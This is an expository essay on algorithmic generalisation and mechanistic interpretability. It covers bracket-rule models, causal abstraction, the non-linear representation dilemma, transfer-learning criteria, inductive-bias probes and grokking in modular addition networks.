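# Algorithmic generalisation as a way of understanding machine learning models

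## What algorithmic generalisation means

Algorithmic generalisation means predicting what a trained machine learning model will do on untested inputs from the algorithm it uses on inputs researchers have studied. The term does not have a settled meaning. Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, use it for a test score, the share of correct answers a model gives when elements and operations from its training data are combined in new ways. Work on predicting a model's behaviour from its algorithm is mostly called mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms that produce a network's behaviour.

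Comparing two rules for judging strings of brackets helps explain algorithmic generalisation. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string. The counting rule accepts a string of n symbols if o(n) = c(n). The nesting rule also requires o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n, so no prefix can contain more closing than opening brackets.

| String | Opening, closing | Counting rule | Nesting rule |
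|---|---|---|---|
| `()` | 1, 1 | accepts | accepts |
| `(())` | 2, 2 | accepts | accepts |
| `(()` | 2, 1 | rejects | rejects |
| `))(` | 1, 2 | rejects | rejects |
| `)(` | 1, 1 | accepts | rejects |
| `())(` | 2, 2 | accepts | rejects |

If every string like the last two is removed, the two rules agree on all that remain. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, built a training set of a million strings this way, half satisfying both rules and half satisfying neither. A model that learned to count and a model that learned to check nesting would both score 100% on this set and on any further strings from the same source, so no test from that source can show which rule a model learned. The two rules disagree on 167,960 of the 1,048,576 possible strings of twenty brackets, because 184,756 have equal numbers of each kind but only one in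 eleven of those is properly nested.

In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution data come from a source that differs in some way. Out-of-distribution inputs can look ordinary. For example, `)(` is simpler than almost anything in that training set.

Ordinary training data also have gaps, though they are not deliberate like the one Li and colleagues made. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine an English-to-Spanish translation model trained on texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. One of its neurons triggers the masculine article. The training data cannot show whether this neuron responds to doctors or to men. If it responds to doctors, the model is choosing gender by profession. A sentence about a male nurse would distinguish the two possibilities. In *You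 Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) call the general problem underspecification. Many settings of a network fit the training data equally well, but some of them solve the problem in different ways and so behave differently on new data. They conclude that standard testing cannot give assurances of safety for widely deployed, generally intelligent systems.

That worry is one reason researchers want predictions that rest on a model's internals. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that people specify how a network learns but not what it learns, and so build systems without knowing how those systems will behave in unfamiliar situations. Li and colleagues draw a comparison with engineering tolerances, which users of an instrument can check to see where it may fail. Eberle, McGee and colleagues (2025) give another motive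 in *We Need An Algorithmic Understanding of Generative AI*. They hope that knowing which algorithms language models use will lead to better architectures and to training that needs less data, and they complain that there are few studies of the question.

### Networks, attention and ablation

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose constants, called weights, are set by training rather than by a person. The numbers these operations produce for a given input are called activations. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly shifts them by small amounts in whatever direction lowers the error on the training data. No one programs the network to count or to track nesting, so if it learns to do either, people have to discover that after training.

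A recurrent network processes one symbol at a time, updating a single list of activations. A Transformer, the design behind most current language models, keeps a separate list for each position in the input and moves information between positions through attention heads. For each position, a head computes a set of attention weights over the positions available to it (in most language models, that position and the earlier ones). The weights are never negative and add up to 1. The head then takes the weighted average of what it extracts from those positions and adds the result to the list for the position being updated. A feed-forward block processes each position separately, and the heads and this block together make up one layer.

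This machinery is enough to check brackets. A head can spread its attention evenly and extract +1 from every opening bracket and −1 from every closing one. The average at position j is then (o(j) − c(j))/j, which is zero at the last position exactly when the counting rule accepts. For the nesting rule, the feed-forward block can flag each position where the average is negative, and a head in the next layer can average the flags. If that second average is above zero at the last position, some prefix had more closing brackets than opening ones.

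The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe such a system. A computational description gives the output for each input. An algorithmic description gives the steps and the intermediate quantities, here a running balance. An implementation description names the parts that carry out the steps, here particular heads and weights. Counting and nesting differ at the computational level, which makes them comparatively easy to tell apart. But several algorithms can also compute the same rule. Instead of keeping a balance, a model could delete every adjacent `()`, repeat until no such pair is left, and accept if nothing remains.

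With unlimited resources, deletion and the running balance give the same answer on every string. But a network has a fixed number of layers. If it had room for only three rounds of deletion, it would correctly accept `()()()()`, which disappears in the first round, but wrongly reject `(((())))`, which is the same length but needs four rounds. A model that kept a running balance would get both right. So the rule alone may be enough to predict a model's answers when its resources suffice, but predicting when they will run out requires knowing the algorithm.

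*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that algorithms stayed fairly consistent across training stages, tasks and model sizes while the components that implemented them changed. This is some evidence that algorithmic descriptions are more stable than descriptions of components. It only indirectly supports the hope that a single model will use the same algorithm on new inputs, because the findings concern stability from one model or task to another.

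Researchers often test whether a component matters by ablating it, which means disabling it or flattening its activity, and seeing how the output changes. For an attention head, flattening can mean forcing it to attend equally to all earlier positions. The results need careful interpretation because, as Hu and colleagues point out, an ablation shows the joint effect of the missing component and of everything that reacts to its absence. When researchers ablated heads in language models, later components partly compensated, by amounts that varied with the input. Neuroscientists have met a similar problem. Briefly silencing a song region in a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing immediately, but after permanent damage to that region, the bird's singing recovers.

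A small effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unused. A large effect shows that the component is relevant, but not what it does. The result also depends on the type of ablation. In the bracket example, one head does all the counting, but making its attention uniform would change nothing because it already attends evenly.

### The inference in three steps

Eberle and colleagues define an algorithm as a finite set of rules or operations that transform inputs into outputs. The following inference uses A to stand for such an algorithm.

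1. On the inputs studied, the model runs A.
2. On the new input, the model still runs A.
3. Running A on the new input settles the output.

If all of this holds, anyone can work out the model's answer by carrying out A by hand. For example, someone who knows that a model counts brackets, and that it will keep counting them, can predict that it will accept `)(`.

The claim about the studied inputs is false if the model gets its answers there in some other way, and correct answers do little to rule that out. The textbook procedure for matching several types of bracket uses a stack, a memory from which the last item stored is the first to come out. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) reports that Transformers trained on such bracket strings, with near-perfect in-distribution performance, did not typically show the attention pattern expected of a stack. Its theory implies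 that even uniform attention can be enough for the task. A researcher who inferred a stack from the correct answers would therefore have found little support in the attention patterns.

A model may also not implement a single algorithm A. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect that learned programs will often behave like ensembles of partial programs and heuristics. A heuristic here is a rule that gives the right answer on only some inputs. An accurate description of the model would then have to include what determines which heuristic applies.

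Interventions on a network can rule out some hypotheses about its algorithm, but *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that an ablation or a replacement of activations supports only a claim about the effect of that edit over the prompts tested. The remaining hypotheses form an equivalence class, a set that the available evidence cannot tell apart. When the only evidence is the network's answers to in-distribution strings, counting and nesting belong to the same class. Causal abstraction sets a stricter standard, under which interventions on the algorithm and on the network must have matching effects.

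A description of how a model handles the studied inputs can be true and still lead to a wrong prediction about a new input, because the model does something else there. Li and colleagues found a clear example in their experiment on bracket models. Some of the smallest models classified at least 99% of in-distribution strings correctly, yet judged out-of-distribution strings by the first symbol alone, accepting any that began with an opening bracket. This heuristic misclassifies half of the in-distribution strings that should be rejected, so the models cannot have been relying on it in-distribution, and studying their answers to those strings would not have revealed it. Li and colleagues hypothesise that the heuristic was left over from early training and that the models had learned to suppress it only on in-distribution strings.

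This makes the step from studied inputs to new ones the hardest to justify. It requires a positive reason to think that the network performs the same computation on the new inputs. One such reason would be that the new inputs keep the algorithm's variables within the range the network can represent and that no previously inactive component takes over.

The last step fails when the description is incomplete. "The model tracks the running balance" names a variable but doesn't say what happens to it, and either bracket rule could use that variable. A procedure for round brackets doesn't cover square ones. If a language model draws its next word at random from a set of probabilities, an algorithm can determine at most the probabilities. One can easily detect an incomplete description by giving it to someone who has never seen the model and asking them what the model would answer.

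### Two directions of reasoning

People also infer that a model has learned an algorithm when it succeeds on inputs far from its training data. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks to report whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Some networks trained only on short strings stayed correct on strings thousands of times as long. Smooth interpolation between training examples cannot explain this, because long strings do not lie between short ones. Van Rossem and Saxe take this to suggest that the networks had learned an algorithm.

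The argument is good but limited, because any test stops at some length. Van Rossem and Saxe note that models can appear to generalise and then fail on inputs further from the training data. Passing the test also doesn't show which algorithm a model uses, since a model that deletes matching pairs of brackets and one that keeps a running count of unclosed brackets could both pass.

Algorithmic generalisation proper means using a known algorithm to predict what a model will do before running it. The predictions cover mistakes as well as successes. For example, if the task is to check that brackets are nested correctly, a model that only compares the number of opening and closing brackets will predictably accept `)(`, which is wrong. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) proposes a suitable test, which uses new data on which the supposed mechanism still applies but the shortcuts that could have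 imitated it no longer work. Success on long strings may be part of the evidence that a model runs a particular algorithm, but the same strings can't then also count as a successful prediction from that algorithm.

### Average error and single outputs

Statistical generalisation concerns average error on data from the same source as the training data. If a model errs on a share p of the strings from some source, the probability that it gets m independent test strings all right is (1 − p)^m, which is about 5% for p = 0.003 and m = 1,000. So if it makes no mistakes on a thousand such strings, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate is below about 0.3%. A great advantage of this method is that it does not require looking inside the model. But the bound holds only for that source. It does not cover `)(` if the source never produces it, and it does not identify which strings the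 model gets wrong. Algorithmic generalisation gives an answer for a particular string from any source, but we can attach a level of confidence to that answer only if we can estimate how likely the steps are to hold.

An explanation of a single output makes a different kind of claim. Suppose a model rejects `(()`, and a researcher shows that it would have accepted the string if one head had drawn less on the first bracket. Joshi and colleagues class this claim as counterfactual, the highest level of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, above claims about correlation and the effects of interventions. They add that even a true counterfactual claim does not carry over to other inputs without a structural model, an account of how the variables depend on one another. To say anything about another string, the researcher would have to know what makes the head draw on that bracket,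 which is already part of an algorithm.

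## When a network can be said to run an algorithm

Predicting a model's answers from its algorithm first requires a standard for saying that the model runs that algorithm and not another with the same outputs. The most developed standard is causal abstraction, which Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) set out for both brains and artificial networks in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models, which are sets of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of other variables. An algorithm's variables are its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and a network's are its activations. Intervening on a variable means overriding its rule, holding it at a chosen value and letting everything that depends on it recompute.

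### Matching interventions

Let L be the network and H the algorithm. Two translations connect them. The first, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, for instance by reading a certain pair of activations as "equal" or "unequal". The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Write L_i for the network after intervention i, and Run for the values that all the variables take once the computation has finished. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

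τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

To compute the left side, researchers intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. To compute the right side, they translate the intervention first and then run the algorithm. If the two sides always agree, the algorithm correctly describes both what the network does and what it would do if someone changed its intermediate results. An algorithm that reaches the right answers by the wrong steps will usually fail this test, provided researchers fix the translations in advance.

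In practice, researchers need sensible values to insert, and an interchange intervention takes these from the network itself. They run the network on one input, the source, and record the activations of some part of it. They then run it on another input, the base, but overwrite that part with the recorded activations. They do the same to the algorithm, replacing the matching variable's value on the base with its value on the source. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Because the inserted activations come from real inputs, they are values the network can produce in that part, although their combination with the rest of the base input may be new.

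### A network that compares two pairs

Psychologists have long used a task in which subjects judge whether two pairs are alike in having equal or unequal items. The pairs (3, 3) and (7, 7) are alike because both have equal items, and (3, 5) and (7, 2) are alike because both have unequal items, but (3, 3) and (7, 2) are not alike. Humans and chimpanzees succeed at versions of this task that use shapes and pictures instead of numbers, while pigeons have not succeeded. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. B1 records whether the first two items are equal, B2 records whether the last two are, and the output is true if B1 and B2 agree and false otherwise.

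Geiger and colleagues give the weights of a small network that runs this algorithm on four inputs x1 to x4. Its units use the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The first layer has four units:

- ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1)
- ReLU(x3 − x4) and ReLU(x4 − x3)

At most one unit in each line is above zero, so the first line adds up to d1 = |x1 − x2| and the second to d2 = |x3 − x4|. The second layer computes ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2. The output unit gives the first two of these a weight of 1 and the last two a weight of −0.99, which makes the output

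ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99(d1 + d2)).

Zero means "alike" and anything above zero means "not alike". When every input is 0 or 1, each difference is also 0 or 1, so there are four cases.

| Example input | d1 | d2 | Before the final ReLU | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | alike |
| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | alike |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not alike |
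| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | not alike |

The network gets all four answers right. To show that it also gets them in the right way, Geiger and colleagues match B1 to the first two units of the first layer and B2 to the other two. The translation maps a pair to "equal" if its two units have the same activation. On real inputs, that happens only when both activations are zero.

An interchange intervention on B1 could use 0, 0, 1, 0 as the base and 0, 1, 1, 1 as the source. The network outputs "not alike" on the base. The units for B1 have activations 0 and 1 on the source. Inserting these into the base run changes d1 from 0 to 1 while d2 stays at 1, so the output becomes "alike". The same swap in the algorithm changes B1 from "equal" to "unequal", which matches B2, so the algorithm also outputs "alike". The network and the algorithm agree for every other choice of base and source from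 the 0/1 inputs too, because the rest of the network depends on the first pair only through d1, which is 0 if the pair is equal and 1 if it is not. Interchange intervention accuracy on these inputs is therefore perfect.

A researcher who had studied only zeros and ones might now predict that the network will compare any four numbers correctly. That would be a mistake. The calculation that shows this is not in Geiger and colleagues' paper, but it needs nothing beyond their weights. If both differences are zero, the output is zero, which is correct. If one is zero and the other is d, the output is d − 0.99d = 0.01d, which is above zero and also correct. If neither is zero, both pairs are unequal and the output ought to be zero. Taking d1 as the larger difference, the output is above zero when

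d1 − d2 > 0.99d1 + 0.99d2,

which simplifies to 0.01d1 > 1.99d2, or d1 > 199d2. So the network errs exactly when both differences are non-zero and one is more than 199 times the other.

For example, the network gets 200, 0, 1, 0 wrong, because 199 − 0.99 × 201 = 0.01. If the 200 becomes 199, the result is exactly zero and the answer is right. The network makes no mistakes on whole numbers from 0 to 199, since no difference can be more than 199 times another unless the smaller one is zero. On four numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, it is wrong about 0.67% of the time, so a test on a hundred such inputs has roughly an even chance of finding no mistakes.

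The network checks whether one difference is negligible compared with the other, not whether a difference is zero. The two checks are equivalent when the inputs are all zeros and ones. More accurately, the network's answer is "not alike" whenever the larger difference is more than 199 times the smaller. This rule correctly predicts the network's answer for any four numbers, including when a difference is zero. The original algorithm correctly described the network on the inputs studied. Interchange interventions would have exposed its limits only if someone had included inputs with very unequal differences, but the boundary can be found from the weights without testing such inputs.

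### Which translations to allow

Geiger and colleagues designed this network by hand so that each variable has its own units, which rarely happens in trained networks. When researchers trained a network on the same task in earlier work, they could not find groups of units that matched B1 and B2, but they did find both variables after rotating the space of activations in a layer. To see why rotation can help, suppose one unit stores B1 + B2 and another stores B1 − B2. Neither unit stores B1 alone, but half their sum equals B1. A method called distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradually adjusting it until swapping the rotated values changes the network's output in the way the algorithm requires.

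Geiger and colleagues therefore say that a network implements an algorithm if some permitted translation turns the network into one that the algorithm abstracts by simple grouping of variables. The translation must be reversible, so that it loses no information, but whether a network qualifies still depends on which reversible translations are permitted. Geiger and colleagues show how odd the results can be with a circuit that has two intermediate variables. The first records whether the first pair is equal, and the second computes the answer to the whole task from all four inputs in one step, which the output then copies. Neither variable records whether the second pair is equal, but the two together determine it, so a reversible translation can turn the circuit into the three-variable algorithm. Setting B1 to "unequal" under this translation means fixing the first variable and also rewiring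 the second so that it depends only on the last two inputs. Few people would say that such a circuit compares the second pair and then compares the two comparisons.

### The triviality objection

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued in 1988 and 1992 that if the mapping from a physical system to a computation is loose enough, almost anything computes almost everything. A common reply, which David Chalmers developed, was that the mapping must also respect cause and effect. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that for neural networks even this is not enough. If the translation of each layer can be any reversible function, then every algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it, under interchange interventions and on a few assumptions:

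- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's steps in their proper order.

Since a layer's activations identify the input, a sufficiently complex function can compute from them the value that the algorithm's variable would have had. The value then appears to have been stored in the network. When researchers swap in a different value, the reverse function can map it to whatever activations produce the output that the algorithm prescribes. These two functions therefore carry out the algorithm, while the network only records the input and provides a way of producing each output.

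This is a serious problem for algorithmic generalisation. If the assumptions hold for a network trained on Li and colleagues' bracket strings, the counting rule and the nesting rule are both abstractions of the network on those strings, even though the rules disagree about `)(`.

A proof that a translation exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train some. They gave language models sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model had to fill in the recipient's name. Their candidate algorithm uses one intermediate variable to record whether the giver is named first or second, then outputs the other name. With a non-linear translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even on models whose weights were still random, which can't do the task at all. In the largest model they tested, with 410 million weights, linear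 translations came close to perfect accuracy only after the model was fully trained. Before that, their accuracy roughly followed the model's own success at the task.

Another experiment is more informative because Sutter and colleagues controlled which algorithm the network used. The network received three pairs of items. Let p, q and r stand for whether the two items in the first, second and third pairs are equal. The task was to compute "(p and q) or (q and r)", which is logically the same as "q and (p or r)". One algorithm combines the results of "p and q" and "q and r". The other combines q with the result of "p or r". Sutter and colleagues trained a small network to store the intermediate results of the first algorithm in its second layer. With linear translations, the first algorithm scored perfectly at that layer and the second scored about 0.75. When they trained a network on the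 second algorithm instead, that one scored perfectly and the first scored about 0.65. With non-linear translations, the gap almost disappeared in both cases.

Allowing only linear translations can therefore distinguish a network's real algorithm from a rival when unrestricted translations can't. But this test favoured linear translations, because the network had been trained to store each intermediate result in its own fixed group of units. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that store a symbol's position in the size of its activations in a way that no linear translation can separate. They also say that nobody has yet found a variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of whether to require linear translations a dilemma, since researchers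 may miss the algorithm if they do and may find whichever one they were looking for if they don't.

Simple translations do not guarantee a single answer either. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively. One of them had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They first looked for circuits, which are subsets of a network's components that researchers say carry out a particular task. They found 85 circuits that each computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed, and on average each circuit allowed 535.8 consistent interpretations of its units as logic gates. They then started with two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways of locating one or the other in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including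 at least one way for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training the network on several logic gates at once reduced the count, but only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues say that large language models might not have the same problem as these toy networks, but that someone would have to show why.

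How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the system. On that view, most of their 45,702 explanations conflict less than they seem to, because all of them compute XOR and so give the same answer for each combination of zeros and ones. Their predictions might differ if someone disabled a unit or entered 0.5. For predicting untested outputs, having thousands of explanations is harmless as long as they give the same answers for the inputs that matter.

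### Letting new inputs decide

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and keep their definition of implementation. They find it hard to see what more than a mapping that gives full control over a system's answers could be needed to explain a fixed list of those answers at one time. But people usually want more than that. They have seen a small sample of the system's behaviour and want to know about the rest, they may train the system further, and they often don't know exactly where the task ends. For these purposes, a true claim of implementation is useful only if its mapping still works on new inputs, and many such mappings don't.

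Geiger and colleagues give the example of a child who correctly compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she does this by the three-variable algorithm, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, she should manage pairs of arrows without further teaching. For that, whatever in her brain records "these two faces match" has to respond properly to matching arrows too. A translation that picks out something the system itself uses is more likely to work for arrows than one that looks up familiar inputs, which has no entry for them. This gives some reason to prefer linear translations, since each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and can easily use whatever such sums reveal. Geiger and colleagues do not make linearity a rule, and expect the right restriction to vary with the kind of system and the task.

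A result from Sutter and colleagues supports this reply. In their main experiments with names, they tested the translation on sentences it had not been trained on, but the names were the same. When they tested it on entirely different names, they could no longer find a working translation for the untrained model, however complex they made it. For the trained model, a non-linear translation was still perfect and a linear one reasonably accurate. The new names therefore distinguished a network that had learned something about the task from one that had not, which new sentences with familiar names had failed to do. However, the experiment did not compare two candidate algorithms for a trained model, so it leaves open whether new inputs would single out one of them.

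The reply also risks being circular, because success on inputs used to establish the algorithm can't also count as a prediction from it. Researchers can avoid this by fitting the translation on one set of inputs, checking that it still works on a second, and making predictions about a third. Geiger and colleagues cite work of roughly this kind, in which variables found with linear translations helped researchers predict a language model's answers to altered versions of a task.

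Even then, the step from the second set to the third is an ordinary inference from past success. If someone had fitted the mapping for the equality network on zeros and ones and then checked it on all whole numbers up to 199, the mapping would have passed every test but failed at 200. Ruling out such failures takes an argument that covers every input, such as the one from the weights.

### Judging by what a network learns next

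Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for the parts of an algorithm inside a network. Morrison (2024), in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes that a network counts as running a given algorithm because of how quickly it learns other tasks. His example is a network that turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 4, 6, 8 and 10. It might double the input and add 2 (2·x + 2), or add 1 and double the result (2·(x + 1)). If the network next has to learn 4x + 2, the first algorithm needs one change, from doubling to multiplying by four, while the second needs two, because it has to become 4·(x + ½). For 4x + 4, the first algorithm needs two changes, to become 4·x + 4, and the second needs one, to become 4·(x + 1). A network that had only memorised the four answers would have to change all of them for either task, so it should learn both equally quickly.

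Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters (2025), in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system’s algorithm*, tried this on 100 small networks that had learned 2x + 2 for inputs between −50 and 50. They fine-tuned each network (continued its training on new data) on six pairs of tasks, such as 4x + 2 and 4x + 4. They assigned a network an algorithm if, in at least five of the six pairs, it learned faster on the task that the algorithm predicted. This classed 13 networks as 2·x + 2 and 54 as 2·(x + 1), and left 33 unclassified.

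They calculate that if each comparison were a coin toss, only about 22% of networks would get a label, and the chance of 67 or more getting one would be below one in ten trillion. The calculation treats the six comparisons as independent, but the tasks are so similar that whatever makes a network faster at 4x + 4 probably makes it faster at 8x + 8 too. So the result shows that the networks differ consistently in what they learn quickly, but not that the two algorithms are the reason.

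The two algorithms give the same output for every number, so the label can't help predict what a network will answer on an untested input. Morrison and colleagues checked this on inputs from 50 to 150 and from 500 to 600, where the networks' outputs might have differed from 2x + 2, and found no significant relation between a network's label and its accuracy. The label does predict later learning. When they added two more pairs of tasks and redid the classification with every possible choice of six pairs out of eight, the labels agreed about 85% of the time on average. Geiger and colleagues say a good explanation should cover behaviour after further training, among other things, so this is a real kind of prediction, but it concerns a network whose weights have since changed.

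The labels also had little to do with the networks' internals. Both x + 1 and 2x could be read perfectly from every hidden layer, whichever label the network had, and a classifier trained on the final weights predicted the label with at most 65% accuracy. The two approaches conflict in the case of a tiny network that Morrison and colleagues built by hand, whose parts plainly compute 2·x + 2. Under ordinary training it learned 4x + 2 faster, as expected. When they added a penalty for differences between its weights, it learned 4x + 4 faster, presumably because that task lets the multiplier and the constant stay equal. By their criterion the network's algorithm had changed, although its weights had not. Morrison accepts that an algorithm depends on the learning rule. This is a strong reason to keep the two questions separate for anyone who wants to know what the network will output as it stands.

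In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues also retrain networks, but they look at what the retrained network predicts rather than how fast it learned. Their method, the inductive-bias probe, tests a model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to extrapolate from limited data in some ways and not others. Researchers first guess what underlying state the model might track, such as the position of the pieces in a board game. In the simplest version, they label each state 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the model on a few labelled examples and see what it predicts for the rest. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the model has organised its knowledge around those states, it should usually give the same prediction for two inputs in the same state, and often different predictions for inputs in different states.

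Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a Transformer with 109 million weights on simulated orbits, and it predicted positions in solar systems it had never seen almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. The model could have done this by using Newton's mechanics or by continuing the curves in some other way. When they fine-tuned it to predict simple functions of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, it extrapolated poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that fitted its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m1m2/r², where m1 and m2 are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m1)),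 which doesn't depend on distance.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model relies on piecemeal heuristics rather than one general law. The comparison with the reference model that recovered Newton's law may be a little unfair, because that model was given the masses directly. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit around a much heavier sun, so the positions alone may not have contained enough information to work out the force. But the missing masses would not explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance, which can be calculated from the positions.

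Vafa and colleagues also tested models trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The models mostly proposed legal moves, but did badly on the probe when the state was the full board. When they fine-tuned models to reconstruct the board from the moves, the reconstructed boards often had errors but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The models seem to have kept the distinctions that mattered for predicting legal moves and blurred some of the others.

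Unlike the labels for 2x + 2, these findings concern a model's outputs, but only after fine-tuning. The strange force laws do not show that the original model would get any particular orbit wrong.

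## Reading an algorithm from the weights of a network that adds

Researchers have recovered a trained network's algorithm most fully for modular addition. Adding a and b modulo p means keeping only the remainder after dividing a + b by p. Clocks work this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Modulo 113, which is prime, 100 + 20 is 7.

### Generalising long after memorising

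In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues trained small Transformers on tasks like this one, using some of the possible pairs of numbers and holding back the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%, while accuracy on the held-back pairs stayed low. If training continued for much longer, accuracy on the held-back pairs often rose sharply too, a delayed improvement they called grokking.

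In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer to add modulo 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers for training and the rest for testing. The network fitted the training pairs early on but needed about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to get nearly all the other pairs right.

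A network can fit the training pairs by storing an answer for each or by learning to add. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts the full table of p² entries with the single operation that produces them all. Most explanations of grokking begin with this difference in size. Nanda and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights a little at every step, so their network kept changing even after it had the training answers right. The network can memorise quickly, but memorising needs larger weights than the rule does, so weight decay pushes the network towards the rule.

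This idea has led to successful predictions. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2023 in which Varma and colleagues treated grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one. If that is right, a network that has grokked should go back to memorising when trained further on too few examples, and a network trained on an intermediate amount of data should show only partial late improvement. Varma and colleagues found both effects and called them ungrokking and semi-grokking. Liu and colleagues also produced or removed grokking by changing the size of the initial weights.

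*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) relates the length of the delay to the gap in size between the memorising weights and the generalising ones. The gap was larger for multiplication modulo a prime than for addition, and the delay was about 3.5 times as long. The theory also implies that there should be no delay without such a gap. Training and test accuracy did rise together on one task without a gap, sparse parity, in which a network reports whether a few chosen digits of a string contain an odd number of ones.

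Weight decay may not be essential. Nanda and colleagues' networks did not grok without it or similar regularisation, but in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks*, Hwang and Park (2026) trained a two-layer network without weight decay, and it reached perfect test accuracy. The results are hard to compare because Hwang and Park's network had no attention and was trained on 80% of the pairs. Nanda and colleagues found that the delay before generalisation disappears with enough training data.

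Hwang and Park think that networks generalise mainly because they learn a task's symmetries, which for addition are a + b = b + a and (a + b) + c = a + (b + c). They measured how far a network's predictions violated these symmetries. In 20 training runs per task, networks reached perfect test accuracy once the violations fell below a rough threshold. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) gives some support to this view, since restricting a network's design to suit the symmetries of modular addition shortened or removed the delay before generalisation.

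### Adding numbers as angles

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found treats each number as an angle. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number called the frequency. Increasing a number by 1 turns it through the angle w, so 113 such steps make exactly k full turns and end where they began. This takes care of the remainder automatically. The network proceeds as follows:

1. It converts a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb).
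2. It finds the cosine and sine of the summed angle:
   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. It gives each candidate answer c, from 0 to 112, the score
   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).
4. It adds up these scores over several frequencies and answers with the c that has the highest total.

The first step is a table of weights with one row for each number. The second step multiplies quantities that depend on a and b. Attention can do this because the attention weights and the values they multiply can both vary with the input. The last two steps need only weighted sums, because cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed for each c.

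For 100 + 20, the candidate 7 scores cos(113w), which is 1 at every frequency because 113w is a whole number of turns. With k = 1, though, the wrong answers 6 and 8 score cos(2π/113), or about 0.998. Every other frequency also has a wrong answer that scores this close to 1. Adding the scores from several frequencies separates the right answer much more clearly, because different wrong answers score close to 1 at different frequencies. Nanda and colleagues' main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than 2.6.

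### Evidence from weights, activations and ablations

The network's internal values rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased, which was the first clue to its algorithm. Any list of 113 values can be written as a constant plus waves of frequencies 1 to 56. In the weights that represent the input numbers, only six of these frequencies were appreciably large, and the later parts of the network used five of them.

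The weights that turn the last hidden activations into scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, the cosine and sine of each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% of their total size left over. Nanda and colleagues found that the activations each pattern uses were close to multiples of cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), which accounted for 93% to 98% of their variation. A formula with one cosine for each frequency, cos(w(a+b−c)), accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

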